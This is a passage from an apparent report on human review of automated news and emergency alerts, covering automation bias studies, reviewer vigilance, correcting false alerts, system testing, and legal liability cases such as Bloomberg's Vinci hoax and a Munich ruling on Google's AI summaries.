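Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both forms in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who had its help responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who faced the same events without it.

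Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't prevent it. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. An editor who has covered fires for 20 years may be more likely than a new recruit to catch an error in an AI draft, though the study didn't test news editors.

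In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from a language model available. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they averaged about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The others received correct suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the first group missing good advice in three cases. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

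The effort of correcting an error affects whether people report it. In a 2025 experiment by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. This suggests that an alert desk should let staff stop an alert with one click and explain why later, so that tired staff don't approve alerts just to avoid filling in a form.

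#### When almost everything is correct

People also miss errors because errors are rare. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

Judging news is a different task, but if reviewers behaved similarly, improving the software would help less than expected. Suppose a desk handles 100 alerts a day and better software cuts the false ones from ten to one. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, the false alerts reaching readers would fall from 1.6 a day to 0.3. That reduction is large, but it is about fivefold instead of tenfold because the reviewers would have become less vigilant.

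Some of these misses happen because people respond too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that this option did not solve the problem in harder searches resembling airport baggage checks. Giving reviewers a few seconds to undo an approval is still worthwhile because the delay is so short.

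A better remedy is to send reviewers batches in which errors are common. Most of the clusters that Tracer flagged as rumours were false, so someone reviewing them would have a reason to stay alert. Someone reading the ordinary feed may go a whole shift without seeing an error. Reviewers who see only flagged clusters would miss the errors that the software fails to flag, so they should also receive a small random sample of unflagged clusters.

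Attention also fades with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half hour. Two people on a desk could take turns reviewing and doing other work, switching every 30 minutes.

Adding a second reviewer may not help if both work together. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with individuals and found them equally likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer or to miss an event it had not reported. If two reviewers each missed 30 percent of false alerts independently, only 9 percent of false alerts would get past both. To approach that figure, the second reviewer should decide without knowing what the first chose.

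### What the reviewer should see

The evidence reviewers see matters at least as much as the number of reviewers. In a 2023 study by Si and colleagues, 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. They were right about 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with relevant passages from Wikipedia, and 74 percent with a language model's explanation, which took them less time than the passages.

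When the model was wrong, workers who read its explanation were right only about 35 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who read the passages. Showing both was no better than showing the passages alone. A reviewer should therefore see the original post, recording or document first, and the software's reasons only on request.

Long explanations can make reviewers trust an AI system's output too much. Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people overestimated how accurate language models' answers were, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence without making the answers more accurate. A one-sentence reason that cites specific evidence, such as "address heard at 14 seconds", is easier to check than a persuasive paragraph.

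Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the software's can also help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such steps reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so staff will probably turn the step off if they can.

Confidence scores help less. In experiments by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in 2020, a score helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score helps reviewers decide which reports to check first, but it adds little if they have no other information to check the software's output against.

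The way a screen presents the score matters too. Tracer used five coloured dots that divided its truth scale into equal parts, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that this approach needed improving. A screen could instead show, for example, that 188 of the last 200 reports with a similar score proved correct. Reviewers may still relax when they see such a high success rate, so the screen should show the score after the evidence.

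The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship's cargo shows how polished presentation can hide weak evidence. The report circulated in the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on unnamed sources. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship, and it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

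Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. People who had seen only the finished report could not check it this way. CNN had four sources but could not establish what the ship was carrying. An opinion article in The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), noted in October that other major outlets had not verified the story. If the account is right, the review worked because the officials went back to the original material, though dangerously late.

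### A specification for the review desk

The rules below combine the evidence above with the thresholds suggested earlier for different events. The exact times are judgements that a service should adjust after testing.

#### What triggers a review

Software should send a report to a person if it mentions a death, names or pictures a suspect, or would alert a whole city to violence. It should do the same when two of its checks disagree, such as when two transcripts of a radio call differ or a trusted account contradicts an official. A surprising claim with only one origin also needs review, even if the source has an excellent record.

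| Report | Human role | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake detected by independent sensors | Review after sending | The alert has already gone out |
| Shooting or explosion, people nearby | 20-second countdown | Send if the report is above the local threshold |
| Shooting or explosion, wider area | Approval | Call a second editor after one minute, then keep holding |
| Death or named suspect | Approval | Hold |
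| Company news found in the company's own release | Ten-second countdown | Send |
| Company news from any other source | Approval | Hold until the deadline, then drop |
| Road closure or other low-harm report | Editing afterwards | The alert has already gone out |

The last column matters most at night and during major events, when the desk is empty or overloaded. If a report needs approval, a service should never publish it just because a timer has expired. That would treat an unanswered request as an approval and remove the protection when staff are busiest.

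Holding an alert for review can also endanger people, because a real gunman may be moving toward those outside the local area. A service that promises citywide warnings has to pay for enough staff to review alerts within a minute or two, or tell its users which hours it covers.

#### What appears on the screen

The reviewer should first see the original evidence, such as the relevant seconds of audio, ready to play, or the first known upload of a picture. Beside it, the screen should show when the event happened, where the evidence places it and how many separate origins the report has. The draft alert should come next, with each name, number and action linked to the words that support it and any unsupported claims highlighted in colour.

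The screen should also show a specific question, such as "Which source saw this happen?", because "Approve?" invites the same reflex as Hawaii's "Are you sure". The specific question would make the reviewer look for an eyewitness, and would have exposed the Megyn Kelly story. Before approving, the reviewer should see the exact text and the number of people who will receive it. Live alerts and tests should use separate logins and different colours. Hara recommended colour coding for Hawaii, and the FCC found that separate live and test environments were already common in the industry.

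#### Who may overrule

Any reviewer should be able to stop an alert alone, with one click. Publishing an alert that an automated check has blocked should take two people, including a senior editor who has reviewed the evidence independently. These rules make it easier to wrongly hold an alert than to wrongly publish one, which is appropriate for reports of deaths and accusations. For urgent local warnings, where missing an event could lead to deaths, one trained editor should be enough to override a block.

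McGinnis expected the FCC to recommend that more than one authorised person validate any high-impact alert that would reach a large share of the population. A commercial service could apply the same rule to any alert that would reach, say, 100,000 phones. The sales department and anyone paid for beating competitors should not be able to overrule a reviewer.

The software must not undo a person's decision by accident. If a reviewer stops a false report and ten more people then post the same claim, the system may detect it as a new event and start another countdown. It should attach the new posts to the stopped report and send it back to the reviewer only if one of them has a new origin. It should also log who decided, what evidence they saw and how long they took. An approval rate of nearly 100 percent with a typical review time of two seconds suggests that reviewers are approving reports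 without checking them.

#### Seeded false alerts

A service can measure how attentive its reviewers are by adding invented reports to the queue and counting how many they stop. Airports similarly use software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The invented reports may also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, reduced misses when targets became rare again.

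If a desk handles 101 alerts a day, two of them false, adding five seeded false alerts raises the false share from 2 percent to nearly 7 and takes 25 minutes of review time. The seeds should copy real failures, such as an old video with a new caption, a drill with its opening announcement removed, or a story that swaps a prosecutor and a defendant. Obviously absurd seeds would only test whether reviewers were paying any attention. Reviewers should know that the service uses seeds, and should learn the answer as soon as they decide.

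The publishing server has to reject every seed (a fake report planted to test reviewers), even if a reviewer approves it, or the test could publish a false report. Marking seeds with a hidden "test" label is risky because software might lose the label before the seed reaches the server. It is safer to give each real report a code that the server requires before publishing, and never to give one to a seed. If a fault deletes the code from a real report, the server holds a real alert instead of releasing a fake one. The service should also stop seeding during a major emergency, when five minutes spent reviewing a fake report could delay a real warning.

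The service should judge the whole desk first and individual reviewers only later, because small samples can mislead. A reviewer who stops all of the first 20 seeded errors could still be missing about one in seven. If the reviewer stops 45 out of 50, the true rate is probably between 78 and 97 percent. With five seeded errors a day spread over three shifts, each reviewer would need about six weeks to reach 50.

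A reviewer who stopped every alert would catch every seed, so the catch rate isn't enough by itself. The service should also check each stopped alert a day later and count how many were true. If a desk catches 90 percent of seeds but also stops 20 percent of true alerts about shootings, its reviewers probably need better evidence on the screen. Telling them to be more careful would only make them stop more alerts.

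## Withdrawing false alerts and testing the system

Some false alerts will get past even an attentive review desk. The harm they do depends on how soon the publisher withdraws them and how many recipients learn they were wrong.

### Withdrawing an alert

The publisher first stops the alert from spreading. The software cancels unsent notifications, scheduled social media posts and any follow-up that another program is writing. It also marks the report as withdrawn, so that a late repost cannot trigger the same alert again. An editor who seriously doubts a report should be able to do all this with one click, because sending can resume if the report proves true.

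The publisher then sends a correction through the same channel to everyone who received the alert. The system needs a stored list of recipients, because selecting people by location a second time would miss anyone who has left the area. Publishers cannot edit a notification sent through Apple News, so Apple tells them to follow up with a clearly labelled correction. Apple also caps notifications at five a day, and publishers that have reached the cap must contact the company before correcting an error. Publishers using an automated service should therefore keep one notification in reserve. They should also write correction templates in advance, since Hawaii's emergency agency took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert, partly because staff had to work out how.

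The correction should say that the event did not happen: "There was no shooting at Riverside Mall. Our 3:12 p.m. alert was wrong." Nextdoor and CrimeRadar remove posts when they find inaccuracies, according to a local newspaper report republished by Firehouse. CrimeRadar's false report of an apartment fire in Longmont, Colorado, later disappeared from the app. Dionne Waugh, a spokesperson for the police in nearby Boulder, objected that removing a post does not clarify whether something happened. A resident who looks for the post and finds nothing cannot tell whether the report was false or the danger has passed. Screenshots also keep circulating, as a screenshot of Nextdoor's false shooter alert did on Reddit.

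Sometimes the publisher loses its evidence for an alert without learning whether the alert was false, for instance when the only witness to a shooting deletes their post. It should then write that it can no longer confirm the shooting, and send a second message once it knows more. A message saying that there is no gunman needs strong evidence, such as a police statement, because someone could be killed if it is wrong. If the alert named the wrong person, the correction should refer to "the man we named at 3:12 p.m." and not repeat the name.

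Downstream systems need corrections in a form they can process automatically. The Common Alerting Protocol has a "Cancel" message type and a field that identifies the earlier message. A news feed can do the same by giving each alert a permanent identifier and repeating it in the correction. A trading program can then find every position it opened because of that alert. If the correction only said "disregard earlier headline", the program would have to work out which headline was meant. The publisher should also ask receiving programs to acknowledge the cancellation, and should resend it to any that do not. Deleting the event from a website, as USGS did after ShakeAlert's false warning, does not alone correct the copies that other services have made.

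The publisher should keep a record of the alert's original text, the evidence, who approved the alert, how many people received it and when the correction went out. The public page should stay at the same address with the correction at the top, so that anyone who follows an old link finds it. If the alert accused someone falsely, the publisher should remove the person's name from the public page but keep the full text privately, because that person may need it as evidence.

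The last step is to publish the cause of the error. USGS did this 40 days after ShakeAlert's error, in a preliminary statement that explained what had gone wrong at each of the five seismometers. Other operators can use such a statement to test their own systems for the same fault. Operators should not delay the correction until they can explain the error. *The Landscape of User-centered Misinformation Interventions* (2023), a review, describes an experiment by Desai and Reimers that found no evidence that explaining an error makes a correction more effective.

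### How many people see a correction, and how well it works

Many people who see a false claim never see it corrected. *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* reports that, on average, fewer than half of the survey respondents who had seen a COVID-19 rumour had also seen its fact-check.

Outside corrections also tend to arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote the first community note on a misleading health post on X, and users took another 7.2 hours to vote on whether the note was helpful. About 88 percent of notes never got enough votes for a verdict, so readers never saw them. A publisher can correct its own alert much faster because it has the list of recipients and doesn't need a vote.

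Corrections from the publisher also seem to persuade people. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) showed 2,862 people a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a Canadian had become an Islamic State executioner. Some then saw CBC retract the story, while others saw an outsider question it.

| What people saw after the false story | Share who still believed the claim |
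|---|---|
| No correction | 63.3% |
| An outsider questioning the story | 53.2% |
| CBC's own retraction | 19.0% |

The outsider only raised doubts, while CBC admitted its reporting was unreliable, so part of the difference may come from the wording. If the same percentages applied to a phone alert, and only half the recipients saw the retraction, about 41 percent of all recipients would still believe the report. If only a quarter saw it, the figure would be about 52 percent. A publisher that writes an excellent correction but posts it only on its website therefore loses most of the benefit.

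Other experiments have found weaker effects. In *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers’ false beliefs?*, a study of young people in China, a fact-check of one false story moved 41.4 percent of participants in the right direction. It left 44.5 percent unchanged and moved 14.1 percent the wrong way, mostly from being unsure about the story to believing it.

A correction can also do harm if it reaches people who never saw the error. In *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption*, Iizuka, Toriumi and colleagues (2021) studied a false rumour in Japan in 2020 that toilet paper was running out. They estimated that about 311,000 people could have seen only tweets spreading the rumour, while 112 million could have seen only tweets denying it. Shops still sold out, although factories had plenty of stock, and the researchers used a statistical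 model to attribute the excess buying to the denials. The data cover only 19 days, and television coverage or empty shelves could have driven both the tweets and the buying. The explanation is still plausible, because someone who reads that there is no shortage may expect other people to panic and decide to buy first. This is a reason to send corrections to the original recipients instead of the whole country.

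Publishers may worry that admitting an error will reduce trust in them. In the CBC experiment, the retraction lowered trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.06 for the outsider's criticism alone. Desai and Reimers, however, found that corrections raised trust in the organisation. Any loss is probably small, but a publisher that cares only about its reputation may still prefer to stay quiet. Publishers should therefore commit in advance to correcting every false alert.

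### Tests before launch

A replay test feeds the system the signals from a past event in their original order and at their original speed. At each moment of the test, the system must not have access to anything published later, so testers must replace live web search with an archive frozen at that moment. A language model's training data can also reveal the outcome. For example, the data for a model trained after 2013 may include reports that the Associated Press tweet about the White House was false. Testers can avoid this problem by using events more recent than the training data, or reduce the risk by changing names and places.

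A fake press release about Vinci, a French construction company, is a good case to replay as a test because a French court established when events happened almost to the second. Bloomberg News received the release by email on November 22, 2016. It falsely announced that Vinci had found serious accounting irregularities and dismissed its finance director. The times below come from the court's ruling, *Freedom of the press and the protection of financial markets* (2024), and the responses are judgements.

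| Paris time | Signal | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 16:05 | The release arrives by email | Hold it and look for the same release on Vinci's website |
| 16:06:04 | Bloomberg publishes its first headline | Keep holding, because Bloomberg is repeating the same release |
| 16:14:07 | Bloomberg starts deleting and correcting its headlines | Drop the report, or send a correction if it has gone out |
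| 17:02 | Vinci denies the report on its website | Report the hoax, with a link to the denial |

Testers should also include real events and measure how long the system takes to report them, because a system that never published anything would pass any test made up only of false reports. The most informative tests are pairs that differ in one important fact. Some of the false reports in the next table come from the errors in Colorado.

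| False report | Matching true report |
|---|---|
| A simulated fire, 40 minutes after the crew announced the exercise | A real fire during the same exercise |
| An old post about an active shooter | A new shooting at the same building |
| One agency story carried by 40 outlets | Two outlets with separate witnesses |
| A "fire rider" accompanies a patient to hospital | An ambulance takes an injured firefighter to hospital |

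The testers should also rehearse a withdrawal by sending an alert to test phones and then supplying an official denial. In a second rehearsal, they should supply a fake denial from a hacked account to check that the system does not withdraw a true warning.

Passing a small number of tests is weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system fails none of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A system that rejects all 50 hoaxes in a test might still publish as much as 6 percent of similar ones. Developers should also set aside some test cases and never use them while building the system, because otherwise it may pass only because it has been fitted to hoaxes they already know.

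#### Running silently beside a human desk

Next, the system processes live signals and logs the alerts it would have sent, without publishing them. Human editors work as usual and cannot see the log. A day later, someone checks whether each alert was true, without knowing whether it came from the software or the editors. Unlike a replay, this test exposes the system to the real base rate, with thousands of ordinary signals for every important event.

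The test can also estimate how many events both the desk and the system missed. Suppose that over a month the desk reports 80 real fires, the system reports 70, and 56 appear on both lists. If the two find fires independently, the total number of fires is about:

80 × 70 / 56 = 100

The desk and the system together found 94 of an estimated 100 fires, leaving about six that neither found. On that estimate, the system's recall is 70 percent. If the desk and the system monitor the same sources, they will tend to miss the same fires, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

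To be 95 percent confident that no more than one alert in 1,000 is false, a service needs about 3,000 alerts in a row without an error. Tracer's disaster feed sends 101 alerts a day, so this test would take it about a month. School shootings are far too rare for such a test, so the service has to rely on replays and human approval for them. It should write down the pass marks before the trial begins, because a team eager to launch can find an excuse for almost any failure. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or a major source.

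### Measures after launch

Four measures cover most of what a service needs to know once it is live.

| Measure | Definition | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per thousand | 1,000 × false alerts / all alerts, for each type of event | Combining all types in one figure |
| People reached | Everyone who received a false alert, including through other services | Counting only the publisher's own subscribers |
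| Minutes to correction | Time from the first false notification to delivery of the correction | Leaving out errors that nobody corrected |
| Missed events | Real events that the system did not report, or reported too late to be useful | Counting only those that users complain about |

An overall error rate can hide a dangerously high rate for one type of alert. Suppose a service sends 950 weather alerts, one of them false, and 50 shooting alerts, ten of them false. Its overall rate is 11 false alerts per thousand, but its rate for shootings is 200 per thousand. Relying on complaints also underestimates errors, because most recipients never learn that an alert was wrong. The service should check a random sample of alerts against police and fire records, and use the same records to look for events it missed.

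Precision takes no account of how many people receive each error. The hypothetical services below each send 1,000 alerts a month.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 10 | 30 |
| Precision | 99% | 97% |
| People reached by each false alert | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| False notifications received | 2 million | 150,000 |
| Minutes to correction | 30 | 10 |
| Person-minutes before correction | 60 million | 1.5 million |

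Service A has higher precision than Service B, but it delivers 13 times as many false notifications, and people spend 40 times as long misinformed. This could happen if A's errors are mostly citywide reports of shootings, while B's are road closures sent to single neighbourhoods. A buyer who compared only precision would choose the more harmful service.

Person-minutes are a crude measure of harm because a false report of a road closure is weighted the same as a false accusation. The service should therefore report errors about deaths and suspects separately. A's true alerts may also reach more people and do more good, so the comparison also needs a count of missed events.

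### Who answers for an error

#### The fake Vinci press release

Two journalists on Bloomberg's "speed desk" in Paris published the fake Vinci release, so the error was human. But the desk did much the same job as an automated alert system, turning company announcements into headlines within seconds. Its first headline went out 64 seconds after the email arrived. Vinci's shares fell 18.28 percent, and investors who sold after the headlines lost €6.5 million.

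The journalists told investigators that they had checked the date and place on the release and formed a general impression of it. They had not read all 590 words or seen the sender's address. According to the ruling, the release had a sensational tone and used English-style legal phrases, although Vinci sent Bloomberg releases only in French. The internet domain was also wrong, and the release did not appear on Vinci's website. Software could have checked the domain and the website in seconds.

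In December 2019 the AMF, the French markets regulator, fined Bloomberg €5 million for publishing information that it should have known was false. The Paris Court of Appeal reduced the fine to €3 million in 2021 because the regulator had overlooked how quickly Bloomberg corrected the error. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the reduced fine on February 14, 2024. In Bloomberg News' *Bloomberg Fined $3.5 Million in French Appeal Over Hoax Release* (2021), Bloomberg described its journalists as victims of "a sophisticated hoax".

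#### A ruling on Google's AI summaries

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). Google's AI Overviews had linked them to scams and subscription traps, apparently by confusing them with other businesses. The connection did not appear in the cited web pages.

Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, and that a publisher is liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It also found that Google could have checked the summary against its sources. Disclaimers that ask readers to verify an alert may therefore offer little protection in Germany.

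The court did not decide whether Google had to check its summaries before anyone complained, because the publishers had already complained. They did so on February 2, and Google asked for more information 22 days later. An alert service could not wait that long, since a false alert does most of its harm within minutes.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction and awards no damages, though Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. A Berlin court reached a different result on June 1 in a trademark case about summaries that recommended cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that those summaries stayed close to the search results, and that a provider is more likely to be liable for text that goes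 beyond its sources. Publishers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep AI text close to its sources. The man who complained about CrimeRadar in Minnesota does not appear to have sued, so there is no ruling in his case to guide publishers.

#### The European Union's labelling rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that a law adopted in July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the substance of these transparency duties unchanged. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

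A publisher does not need the label if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. For this exception, the European Commission's guidelines (2026) require a review that examines the substance of the text and includes, at a minimum, fact-checking. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the review. The responsible person's name and contact details should also be easy to find, which would help police who need to report a false alert.

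By this standard, an alert that goes out because nobody stopped a countdown needs a label. An editor who approves a suggestion after one second would struggle to show that the review was substantive. In the guidelines' examples, an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page needs a label, but a safety warning that a public official has approved does not.

The label must be visible when people first encounter the text. CrimeRadar shows its disclaimer above the summary after a user opens an alert, according to Firehouse. A European app that did the same would probably show its label too late, because the user would already have read the notification.

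The duty falls on the organisation that uses the AI system, so it may not cover an app that only passes on another company's alerts. The law firm Covington reported that a draft of the guidelines excluded companies that only transmit AI text made by others. The draft still encouraged them to keep any labels.

Article 50 does not require the text to be true. A service could comply by labelling a false report of a shooting as AI-generated. Any liability for the error would come under other laws, such as those on defamation or market manipulation.

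#### Would liability slow useful warnings?

The main argument for liability is that without it, publishers bear too little of the harm they cause. In the earlier example of a death report, having to pay for that harm would raise the publisher's own threshold from 50 percent to the right level, 90 percent.

Public embarrassment may not be enough to change behaviour. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable drop in misleading posts by X users after other users publicly corrected them. A company with paying customers may respond more strongly than an individual, but an app that gains attention from alarming alerts may not.

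The argument against liability is strongest for urgent warnings, because the publisher receives only part of their benefit. In the wildfire example, the right threshold was 10 percent. Suppose the publisher must pay for the whole harm of a false alert, 1 unit, but gains only 1 of the 9 units of benefit from a true one, through subscriptions and reputation. Its threshold becomes 1 / (1 + 1), or 50 percent, so it will hold back warnings that are between 10 and 50 percent likely to be true, which people near the fire would have wanted.

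Bloomberg similarly argued that the threat of large fines would deter journalists who act in good faith. The French court answered that journalists cannot be penalised for market manipulation if they followed the rules of their profession, did not profit from the false report and did not intend to mislead the market. Google's lawyers warned in Munich that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court found that they had not substantiated this. No one in either case measured whether liability delays true reports.

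Liability for carelessness, as in the French case, fits alert services better than liability for every error. A publisher that ran the expected checks on a wildfire report and stated its uncertainty would not have to pay if the report proved false, but one that skipped a five-second look at a company's website would. Courts could also follow the Paris judges in reducing penalties for prompt corrections, which would give publishers a reason to admit errors quickly. The rule can be stricter for accusations against named people, because delaying them by an hour seldom puts anyone in danger.
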